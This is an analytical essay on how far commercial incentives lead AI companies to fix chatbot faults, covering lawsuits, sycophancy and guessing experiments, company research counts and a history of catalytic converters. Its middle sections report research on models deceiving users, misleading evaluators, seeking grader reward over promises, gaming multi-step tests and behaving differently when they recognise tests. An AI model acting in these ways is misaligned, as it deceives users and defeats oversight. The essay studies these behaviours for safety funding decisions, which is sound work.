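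The lawsuit may have made OpenAI work faster, but some of the work began before it. GPT-5, which was better at resisting delusional thinking, came out the same month the Raines sued, so OpenAI must have trained it before the suit. The head of safety systems had also told colleagues in June what his team was doing for vulnerable users. By then, Altman had been receiving strange emails from users for about three months.

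State governments took longer still. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o, the model that prompted many of the complaints, from ChatGPT eight months before the October suits, so these cases came too late to correct it. Their main effect on safety will probably be to make companies expect to pay for future faults.

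Character.AI, which offers chatbots as companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion, and it had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, as Futurism (2026) reported. The bankruptcy has not taken the product off the market. In December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction for a little over $32 million, subject to a court's approval, and that the service would keep running, though the accounts of under-18s won't transfer to the new owner. It is also uncertain how much the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy, since a company can go bankrupt for many reasons.

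### Models that guess

Chatbots have made up facts since the first ones went on sale, and the industry knows it. In autumn 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, looked at the questions that leading models failed to answer correctly and measured how often each model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting it didn't know. The figure was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 11% and 4% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

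If customers punished guessing severely, the companies at 50% and 59% would have had to catch up with Google or lose their business. They may still have to, but so far models that usually guess are competing at the top of the same market as models that hardly ever do.

Models can be made to guess less, so the cause is something else. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 includes results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models had to answer without searching the web. The last column below uses Artificial Analysis's measure, which divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't get right.

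| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 93% |
| GPT-5 main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 87% |

OpenAI cut the guessing rate of its small reasoning model by two-thirds, while the share of correct answers fell by only two percentage points. Guessing barely changed in the default model, which far more people used. The October update made ChatGPT much less likely to respond badly to people in distress, a fault that had led to lawsuits and headlines. The same update didn't reduce guessing, which people had got used to. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* shows wrong answers on SimpleQA rising from 49% to 52%.

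There are two reasons not to read too much into this. With web search switched on, as it is by default in ChatGPT, GPT-5's main model made 26% fewer false claims than GPT-4o, so OpenAI was making progress where most customers would benefit. And a high guessing rate doesn't always mean many more errors. Suppose one model can answer 90 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses wrong on six of the other ten, while another can answer 60 correctly and guesses wrong on four of the other 40. The first model's guessing rate is 60% and the second's is 10%, but the first makes only two more errors, and the second leaves 36 questions unanswered. Many customers would sensibly choose the first.

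People who don't know a subject can't tell a confident wrong answer from a right one, but anyone can notice an admission of ignorance. A company that reduces guessing therefore makes its model look less capable right away, and users see little of the benefit.

### When correction is quick

The speed of these corrections depends a great deal on when the clock starts.

| Fault | From first known warning to outcry | From outcry to first correction |
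|---|---|---|
| Bing's hostility | about 3 months | days |
| ChatGPT's flattery | about 1 month | 2 days |
| Grok's antisemitism | none | less than a day |
| Grok's undressed images | about 5 months | about 10 days |

Companies responded quickly once a fault became a scandal. Before that, three of the four faults had lasted weeks or months after somebody pointed them out.

The faults that companies corrected fastest were visible to anyone, in screenshots or on X itself, and embarrassing enough to make the news. They were easy to attribute because a particular company had just released a product or update. They also had a simple remedy, such as limiting conversations or returning to last month's model. ChatGPT's milder flattery had no such remedy, since returning to an older version would have meant losing OpenAI's gains in coding, and it lasted until August. Guessing is neither easy to see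 nor very embarrassing, because every company's models do it to some extent.

It also matters whether customers dislike the fault. Users' complaints seem to have been enough to end the April update, which OpenAI began to reverse during the update's first weekend. Days later Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, mentioned hearing from several journalists who were still looking to write about it. But customers also got Bing's limits loosened and GPT-4o restored, and they did nothing to stop Grok's images undressing people. Industry is therefore likely to fix a fault anyway only if customers notice it and object to it. When the victims are other people or users enjoy the fault, a better guide for a funder is whether a regulator or a court is likely to act.

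All these cases are also a biased sample, because they are on record only because somebody noticed the fault and complained publicly. Suppose chatbots have 100 serious faults. Twenty become public, and companies quickly fix 18 of them. Companies also happen to fix four of the 80 that stay hidden. Someone studying only the public cases would conclude that the market corrects 90% of faults, when the true figure is 22%.

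The numbers are invented, but the bias occurs in practice. Microsoft's managers believed they had received no complaints about Bing when there were complaints on the company's own forum. If OpenAI had released only the March version of GPT-4o, and not the more extreme April version, there might have been no scandal, no rollback and much less urgency about testing for sycophancy.

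## Experiments on what users and graders reward

Researchers can build a fault into a chatbot, assign people to it at random and ask whether they would use it again, without waiting for somebody to notice the fault and complain. The answers help a funder estimate p0, the chance that a method comes into use without outside research, because companies have the most reason to fix what their customers dislike.

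### An adviser that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested sycophancy on 1,604 people in two experiments. The version that *Science* published under the same title in 2026 added a third experiment and 801 more people.

They first compared 11 AI models with human advisers. Their main result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% appears to mean percentage points, because people affirmed the user's actions 39% of the time on general advice questions, and the researchers report each model's lead as the difference from that rate. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit disputes where other Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

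In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. People who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or put things right. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

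The other 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply. Sycophancy affected their judgement much more than in the live chat, making them feel 62% more in the right in one experiment and 43% in the other. But the first of these experiments found the same 9% and 13% advantages as the live chat, so the more realistic setting reduced the harm without reducing the commercial reward.

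These experiments had no neutral AI, so people may have been reacting to criticism more than to flattery. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compares a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, whose answers a second model stripped of approving language, and a challenging one that questioned the user's views. In one experiment, 500 people talked briefly to all three versions without knowing which was which, then chose the one they would most like to continue with.

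People chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. So flattery is popular even when the alternative isn't criticism. But 45% of people chose one of the other two AIs, which might be enough to support a less flattering product in a real market.

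### Whether users tire of flattery

A market could still correct sycophancy if people came to dislike it with experience. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three AIs or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, on subjects where uncritical approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

Throughout the three weeks, people with the sycophantic AI found their conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one did. They also felt more understood, and this difference grew over time. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family, and the gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time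 with other people.

One possible reason is that users mistake flattery for accuracy. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Someone who wants an impartial adviser could therefore pay for a sycophantic one and be satisfied with it.

The evidence that sycophantic AI does harm is less consistent than the evidence that people prefer it. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic AI didn't make people blame the other party more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI. The disapproving AI may therefore have caused part of the effect in the earlier experiments by making people more willing to apologise. The two teams measured different outcomes, though, so their results don't directly conflict.

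### Training on approval

Developers use people's ratings to choose between models and also to train them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how such training affects people's ability to judge accuracy. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

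| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models at question answering or programming, but evaluators approved of their work more often. The question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few simple tests evaluators thought to run.

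Wen and colleagues paid the evaluators twice as much for a correct judgement of an answer as for an incorrect one, so the evaluators had a reason to look for accuracy rather than flattery. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds against 540, but still made more mistakes. Customers who care about accuracy can therefore reward a model for hiding its errors if checking takes more time or skill than they have.

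The models were small even for 2024, and the programming reward was an automatic stand-in for human ratings. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. A company can train on correctness wherever it can reliably check answers, and it has a commercial reason to, because customers eventually discover that a program doesn't work.

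In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. OpenAI later used the same kind of signal in its sycophantic GPT-4o update. In one setting, a tool for booking travel failed, and the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked to the model as they might to a therapist and gave high ratings when it supported a harmful wish, such as taking drugs, so the model learned to encourage such wishes.

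Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable in this way. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and encouraged only them, giving everyone else appropriate advice. The training did not change its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

A company relying on its own market research could easily approve such a model. Suppose the vulnerable 2% of users give a thumbs up to 40% of safe answers and 90% of harmful ones, and everyone else gets the same answers as before. Giving the 2% harmful answers instead of safe ones raises overall approval by 0.02 × 50 percentage points, or one point. The company would see a small improvement, and the other 98% of its customers would have no new reason to complain.

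The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

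Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how many real users would reward it. It does show that a few such users can be enough to produce the behaviour, and that the average rating can rise while a small group is treated much worse.

### Faults that customers never see

Users can examine the bad advice they receive, but some faults leave no trace in the product. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's work, and the model may come to follow what it believes the grader rewards instead of what its users or developers want. This is called reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, customers get the same answers from a reward-seeking model as from an aligned one.

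Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and trained copies of each on invented documents. For some copies, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. For the others, the documents described the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

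| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on average, although the trend varied by test. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers and left out the grader, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

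The percentages come from a single run aimed at capability, without safety training, so they don't describe the o3 that OpenAI sold. But safety training might not remove the fault. A model that correctly guesses what a safety grader will reward will score as well as one that shares the developer's aims, so the training won't push it to change.

Reinforcement learning also makes models better at work that customers pay for. If more of it makes them more sensitive to graders, commercial pressure could be causing this sensitivity as well as leaving it uncorrected. Companies do have a reason to deal with the visible part of the problem, such as a coding assistant that rigs its tests. The hidden part may be connected to it. Højmark and colleagues found that training another model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points. But punishing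 only the cheating that a grader can detect could teach a model to cheat undetected.

Test awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, is just as hard for a customer to see. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several Claude models, it found no unprompted sabotage of research but couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the tests. An alternative is to monitor models during real work, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

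Whether a model that recognises tests behaves worse outside them depends largely on how often it also suspects a test during ordinary work. A model that suspects a test in 95% of tests and 5% of ordinary jobs could save its good behaviour for the tests. If it suspected a test in 95% of ordinary jobs too, it would have to behave well almost all the time to avoid being caught.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that they treated a situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. Anthropic found strong signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the model's choices changed, which leaves readers unable to tell whether the audit made the model look safer than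 it is.

Customers are unlikely to demand a model that is worse at recognising tests, because the ability to recognise tests probably also helps a model recognise scams. A business that ran its own safety tests before buying would face the same problem as Anthropic and AISI.

### What profit pays to fix

Methods that fix faults users notice and dislike have a high p0. When users enjoy the fault, p0 is lower, and so is p1, the chance that companies use the method if somebody develops it. A company that removes flattery risks lower ratings even if the method is free. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve sycophancy, and suggest that regulators could require tests for it before release.

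When users can't observe a fault, no sale depends on fixing it, so p0 is again low. Customers also have no reason to resist the fix, so p1 depends mostly on what it costs the developer. A low-cost way to reduce reward-seeking would therefore resemble Method B in the earlier example, which had a 1% tax and the highest value of the three. p0 wouldn't be zero, because companies study some of these faults without pressure from customers. OpenAI researchers worked with Apollo Research on the o3 experiment, and Anthropic chose to measure test awareness in its own models.

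Laboratory ratings of what users enjoy are limited evidence of what they would buy over the long term. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they would return to the sycophantic AI, but they didn't have to pay for it. Ibrahim and colleagues paid people to take part and gave them a $10 bonus for finishing all 12 conversations. People dropped out at similar rates whichever AI they had, but the bonus gave them a reason to stay, so these rates reveal little about which AI they would have kept using without it.

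*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes experiments in which people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice immediately after the conversation, and preferences can fade, so the researchers then ran a month-long experiment with OpenAI to look for a lasting change.

Ratings from a short experiment probably predict the market for personal advice better than the market for coding assistants. A business that uses a coding assistant for a year will find out which programs failed and can change supplier, but someone who follows flattering advice about a quarrel may never learn that franker advice could have saved the friendship. In the market for personal advice, OpenAI's own test before the GPT-4o update also found that users returned more often to the flattering version.

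## What companies research and what they adopt

The experiments on users suggest that companies have little commercial reason to fix faults that customers enjoy or can't see. If so, company researchers are likely to publish little work on those faults. Published papers are also the easiest evidence for a funder to find when estimating p0, the chance that companies would use a method without outside research.

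### Two counts of company papers

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. They read each title and abstract and put the paper in whichever of 11 areas fitted it best.

This method would miss unpublished research, so they also judged how much each area would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful. They used these judgments to predict where companies' efforts would grow.

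| Area | Papers | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | no large fall |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | no large fall |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | no large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | no large fall |
| Power-seeking | 3 | some growth |
| Honesty | 3 | some growth |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | some growth |
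| Safety by design | 2 | continued neglect |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | continued neglect |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | continued neglect |
| Controlling untrusted AI | 0 | some growth |

Companies have a different reason to avoid each of the three areas expected to stay neglected. Model organisms are AI systems that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as deceptiveness, to study it. A company that builds one may produce evidence that leads to new regulation. If its products later cause similar harm, a court may be more likely to find it negligent because it knew of the danger. Multi-agent safety concerns accidents between AI systems, where it can be hard to tell which company is to blame. Safety by design means building AI in new ways that would make it easier to prove safe, which could take many years and might produce weaker systems at first.

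These predictions are a rough guide to p0, but they leave out what a company's staff and leaders value. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done some work that their incentives discourage. Anthropic researchers pioneered work on model organisms, and OpenAI later worked with Apollo Research on something similar, the experiment that gave copies of o3 false beliefs about their grader.

The counts also leave out some work, such as Melting Pot, DeepMind's published tests of how well AI agents cooperate. The search missed these tests partly because a title like "Melting Pot 2.0" contains none of the search terms. The largest area includes both RLHF, which companies already use, and debate, which is much further from use. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the part that would bring benefits sooner, so a funder shouldn't assume from the area's 31 papers that industry is doing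 enough research on debate.

Delaney and colleagues thought governments and philanthropists might usefully support research on safety evaluations, no matter how much of it companies did. This was an exception to the usual advice to avoid crowded areas. Companies have good reasons to research these evaluations, but they also have an incentive to design tests that their own models will pass.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, 2025) looked instead for research on harms that appear once people use a product. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They used a language model to pick out the 1,178 papers about safety and reliability, and split credit for joint papers by the number of authors from each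 institution.

Strauss and colleagues' best-known figure is that only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. The total includes papers about making models more capable. They classed 16% of the total, or about 244 papers, as safety and reliability research. If all 67 of the high-risk papers were about safety, they would be about 27% of the companies' safety research. The real share is lower, because many of the papers on subjects like finance weren't about safety, but the 4% figure still makes the neglect sound worse than it was.

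Universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies overall, but the companies had almost as many on made-up facts and other errors (24 against 28). The companies had far fewer on medicine (9 against 53) and misinformation (8 against 53). This is roughly what one would expect from the industry argument, since customers have reason to complain about errors, while the victims of misinformation are often people who aren't customers.

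The category covering flattery, persuasion, addiction and reward hacking contained only 6 company papers and 16 university papers, less than half a percent of each group's total. None of them covered addiction or relationships with chatbots. Commercial incentives could explain why companies neglect these subjects, but not why universities, which don't sell chatbots, neglect them too. Strauss and colleagues point out that outsiders can't see how people use the products, which makes these subjects hard to study from a university. They found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they would have missed a paper on flattery that used none of those keywords there.

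Neither count is a good record of what companies use. Strauss and colleagues' data seem to leave out the InstructGPT paper, which described how OpenAI applied RLHF to its products. Its 13,000 citations would have raised OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters. The number of papers also fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been keeping results from competitors. A funder looking only at the count could mistake withheld results for a loss of interest.

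### Why a wanted change may not reach the model

Only four papers in Strauss and colleagues' data dealt with moderation and filtering. Yet Rohin Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, says filters are among the easiest safety measures for a company to change. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that he had some faith in researchers to fix problems as they came up. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025 and published in June 2026, he explained why some fixes are much harder than others. He was speaking for himself, not for Google.

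A company like Google DeepMind has to produce a single model that meets perhaps 100 requirements. The model must follow instructions, behave safely, answer quickly and speak many languages, and a change that improves one of these can unexpectedly make another worse. Suppose a new set of safety training examples has an independent 1% chance of hurting the model's performance on each of the other 99 requirements. The chance that it hurts at least one is 1 − 0.99⁹⁹, or about 63%. If it does, the company has to find the problem and either fix it or give up on the examples.

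A company can therefore want many safety changes but manage only a few at a time. Filters can't solve every problem, but they avoid most of this trouble because they sit outside the model, so staff can aim them at particular requests without retraining it.

Shah thinks companies care about safety, and he notes that DeepMind paid for an AGI safety team long before it had to. But he advises outsiders to treat companies as "apathetic" because they are too busy to work out how to use somebody else's idea. An outsider who wants a change should explain exactly what the company has to do and why nothing else it cares about will suffer.

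Shah works for one of these companies, so he may judge its motives kindly. His own team can only advise, and Google's chief executive can overrule it. Outsiders can't easily tell a company that is too busy to make a change from one that won't hire enough people to make it. The advice is sound in either case, because both kinds of company are more likely to accept a finished proposal than a promising idea. The advice would help less with a company that understood the proposal and rejected it because it cost too much.

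Shah's account also shows that adopting one method can mean giving up another, a loss that the alignment tax leaves out. Suppose a safety team can make five changes to the next model and already has 20 worth making. Even a method with no alignment tax has to take another one's place. If the new method has a benefit of 10 and the one it displaces has a benefit of 8, the net benefit is only 2, so a funder who counted the full 10 would overvalue the research.

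### What outsiders can offer

Shah's first suggestion is to ask somebody at the company, before starting, whether the work would be useful. He thinks surprisingly few researchers do this. (He gets too many emails to answer them himself, but expects that most of the people who report to him would be fairly excited to help.)

The company also has to care about the problem at the time. The researcher should then offer either a solution or a way to measure the problem. Shah values research that only improves understanding and thinks it can lead to better solutions later, but he says his team is unlikely to use it soon.

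Before adopting a method that works, a company will want to know how much computing it needs, how long it keeps users waiting and how many teams have to cooperate to build it. A method that requires reading a model's internal state and changing the software around the model is much harder to introduce than a separate monitor. Anthropic's least compute-intensive filter against weapons requests combines a probe inside the chatbot with a second model, which is probably easier for Anthropic's own staff to arrange than for an outsider.

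Datasets, tests and monitors are easier to adopt. Shah said he would find a dataset fairly compelling if it improved a measure he cared about without harming three others where he might have expected trouble. He also wants researchers to start with the simplest method and try hard to make it work. Academics have an incentive to publish something new, and they may spend so little time on the standard method that their own looks better than it is.

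This advice should raise p1, the chance that companies use a method if somebody does the research. It may also raise p0, because a company might independently develop a simple solution to a problem it already cares about. But Shah said that his team had plenty of ideas and knew what it needed to do, and that the hard part was getting measures to work inside the product. If he is right, an outsider can still help, but more by doing the tedious checks that nobody at the company has time for than by publishing another idea.

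### From research to a released product

The chance that companies will adopt a line of research can change suddenly, as it did with research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Researchers kept finding jailbreaks and concluding that companies were bad at aligning their models. Shah said Google DeepMind hadn't tried to stop them, because its models weren't yet capable enough for misuse to worry it much. By the time of the interview they were capable enough, and he said his colleagues would "definitely use" research on defences. Someone who had checked two years earlier would have found the company using very little of this research and might have dismissed the whole subject. Shah's statement is a promise, and it includes no example of an outside defence that the company had put into a product.

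Google DeepMind doesn't necessarily use its own published methods either. One of them, MONA, deals with cheating that takes more than one step. Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns 10 points if the program passes. Its program has a 50% chance of passing thorough tests and is certain to pass easy ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model averages 5 points with thorough tests and 10 with easy ones, so it learns to write easy tests.

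MONA instead rewards each step separately. An overseer, either a person or another AI system, scores how useful the tests look for what comes next, and the later result doesn't affect that score. If thorough tests get 8 points and easy ones get 3, the model has no reason to prepare the cheat. This works even if the overseer would never have recognised the two steps together as cheating. The idea is old, and some people have called it process supervision. Shah thinks his colleagues' main contribution was showing that it works with existing language models.

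MONA may have an alignment tax, because a model can't learn a brilliant plan that its overseer doesn't understand. Shah guessed that with current models the tax might be negative, since scoring each step separately shows which steps were good. But people would have to supply many more judgements, and his colleagues' paper didn't test this. When Wiblin asked whether companies could soon use MONA in their most capable models, Shah, the head of alignment at the company that invented, tested and published the method, said only "plausibly".

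Companies also use methods they haven't published. Mowshowitz complained that Google DeepMind's safety report for Gemini 3 Pro gave no figures for a test that had been important in ruling out dangerous hacking ability. Shah replied that the test was good enough for the decision but still under construction, and that getting a test ready for a paper takes substantially longer. This explanation is reasonable, but outsiders still can't check the decision. Shah's solution is to give outside auditors enough access to see the examples and how the company graded them.

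A system card, the document that a company publishes about a new model, can confirm that a method reached a product. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, for example, is good evidence that the company now measures sycophancy. Anthropic had a sycophancy test earlier, but OpenAI had been working on its own tests, so the card is weak evidence that Anthropic's test was the reason. To estimate counterfactual adoption, a funder would need to know where OpenAI's staff got the idea and when they would have had it without Anthropic's test.

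Some research influences a company's work without appearing in its products. Shah said an outside paper on predicting models' test results shaped how he thought about combining many tests into one measure of AI progress. The paper influenced research at a frontier lab, but nobody could detect that influence by examining Gemini.

Quick adoption isn't always a good sign. Two or three years before the interview, many people wanted to add alignment papers to models' training data so that models would be better at helping with alignment research. Shah said that opinion had since almost reversed. People now worry that a model could learn to imitate the malicious AI systems it reads about, or learn how to get around the safeguards that researchers are planning. Shah thought that a company that had adopted the earlier advice and stuck to it would have made a mistake.

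### What alignment researchers think

Some researchers avoid profitable methods because they don't want to help make AI more capable. In 2024 AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on this issue. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that respondents generally disagreed with two claims: that nobody should do alignment research if it has "some probability" of also making AI more capable, and that improving capabilities and working on alignment are "mutually exclusive" goals. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be much more hostile to such work than those colleagues actually were.

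A critic objected that both statements are extreme. "Some probability" could mean one in a million, and the advance could be any size, so even someone very wary of improving capabilities could disagree with the first statement. The second is even stronger, because two goals are mutually exclusive only if nobody can pursue both. The answers show that few researchers want an absolute ban, but not how much extra capability researchers would accept for a given gain in safety, which a funder needs to know.

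Berg and colleagues suggest that researchers think capabilities are advancing so fast that alignment work adds little to the speed. This is only an interpretation, though it would fit with the finding that more than 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. A researcher could also believe, as Christiano did, that alignment work speeds up AI but is still worth doing.

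The sample has problems too. AE Studio found nearly everyone by posting on LessWrong, whose readers may not be typical of researchers at AI companies. It promised to donate $40 to charity for each respondent with a current grant for alignment work. The list of donations in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* accounts for 93 people, so perhaps a quarter of the sample didn't qualify. AE Studio says stricter rules about whom to include wouldn't have changed the main results, but the answer to at least one question depends on who counts as a researcher. A reader who filtered the data found that about 55% of those who had published a paper supported a pause, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't.

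Newer polls don't yet offer much of a check. CaML's *what is the alignment community thinking* describes a poll that began with 14 researchers, so one person changing their answer would shift a result by about seven percentage points. CaML intended the poll mainly to start a discussion.

AE Studio's respondents also rated research areas, and were most enthusiastic about interpretability and safety evaluations, two of the four largest areas in Delaney and colleagues' count. They were least enthusiastic about theoretical work, including provably safe designs. Companies had published only two papers on safety by design, and Shah thought they were unlikely to use theory soon. The papers, the testimony and the survey all suggest that such work has a low p0 and, for now, a low p1.

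These three pieces of evidence are not independent, however. Some of the survey's respondents worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and others may have chosen subjects that would help them get jobs there. AE Studio suspects that researchers prefer interpretability and evaluations partly because they can make visible and prestigious progress quickly, though it has an interest in that explanation because it works on neglected approaches itself. Despite preferring the popular areas, respondents generally thought that current research was not on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives, and that it left too many plausible approaches untried.

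## Costly techniques prepared before a law or a crisis

Provably safe designs and the imaginary Method C, which has a benefit of 50 but a tax of 40%, look like poor investments while no company wants to use them. They may still be worth funding because a developer's safety budget can change suddenly. An accident, a law or an agreement between governments might make a 40% tax acceptable within months, but developers could only use a method that already existed. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to do something later, even if the need never arises.

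Suppose there is a 20% chance of a mandate strong enough to cover Method C. The other numbers are also invented.

| | Chance | Use if the method is ready | Use if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| No mandate | 80% | 1% | 0% |

With the research, the chance of use, p1, is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.148. Without it, the chance of use, p0, is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Using the earlier formula, value = B × (p1 − p0), we get a value for Method C of 50 × (0.148 − 0.04), or 5.4. Method C was worth only 0.5 when its chance of use was 1%, and Method B, with its 1% tax, was worth 4. Method C is worth more than 4 as long as the chance of a mandate is above about 14%, though a mandate might change Method B's value too.

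The 20% in the last column matters just as much. It is the chance that companies would develop and use the method after the mandate with no earlier research. If that chance were 60%, Method C would be worth only 1.4. Cars and refrigerators provide some evidence on this, but a strict rule eventually arrived in all the cases below. Plenty of other techniques were presumably prepared for rules that never came.

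### Catalytic converters

A catalytic converter passes a car's exhaust over metals such as platinum, which help turn pollutants into less harmful gases. According to Dexter's *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (1979), firms were already selling converters for other uses in the 1950s. In 1957 the carmakers' own researchers called them the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons (unburned fuel), but warned readers not to expect them on cars soon. One obstacle was leaded petrol. According to the magazine Distillations, lead coated the catalyst in an early converter by the inventor Eugene Houdry, who turned to forklifts and factory chimneys instead.

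Converters affected car design before carmakers installed them. A 1963 California law allowed the state to require exhaust controls within a year of certifying that practical, affordable ones existed. In March 1964, the carmakers said they couldn't install any before the 1967 models. In June, the state certified four devices, three of them converters from independent suppliers. In August, the carmakers announced that they could meet the requirement on the 1966 models, mostly by adjusting their engines and adding air pumps.

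Those converters would have no value under the formula because no carmaker used them, but they triggered the rule and probably made cars cleaner a year earlier. A costly AI safety method could have a similar effect if it showed a regulator that protection was possible and companies then found a cheaper way to provide it.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 went much further, requiring cuts of about 90% in the main exhaust pollutants by 1975 and 1976. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, writes that no existing technology met these limits and that carmakers would probably not have acted without them. The early converters weren't ready for everyday driving, which fits Dexter's account. When the catalyst maker Engelhard announced in 1972 that a converter had lasted the required 50,000 miles, Ford objected that the test had used special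 fuel and oil that drivers couldn't buy. Carmakers could fit converters widely only after the government negotiated the removal of lead from petrol.

Most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. These cut emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide but not nitrogen oxides. A "three-way" converter could cut all three, but General Motors' head of environmental affairs called it "a theoretical possibility" in early 1975. Volvo was selling cars with one in California by late 1976. So the rule put an existing technique into use and then helped produce a better one.

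Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of Emissions Regulation on Vehicle Attributes, Cost, and Price*, report estimates that the cost of emission controls rose to $875–1,350 per car by 1981, in 2002 dollars, as the limits tightened, and then fell only slightly by 1994. They cite a study in which carmakers absorbed the whole cost at first and passed two-thirds of it on to buyers a year later.

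Still, converters cost less than they seemed to. General Motors told Congress that a $150 converter would pay for itself in fuel, because engines with one could run more efficiently and still meet the limits. The converter had a negative tax compared with other legal ways to build a car, and probably a positive one compared with a car with no controls. A law changes the baseline, so if every developer has to reach some level of safety, the cheapest way to reach it becomes a commercial advantage.

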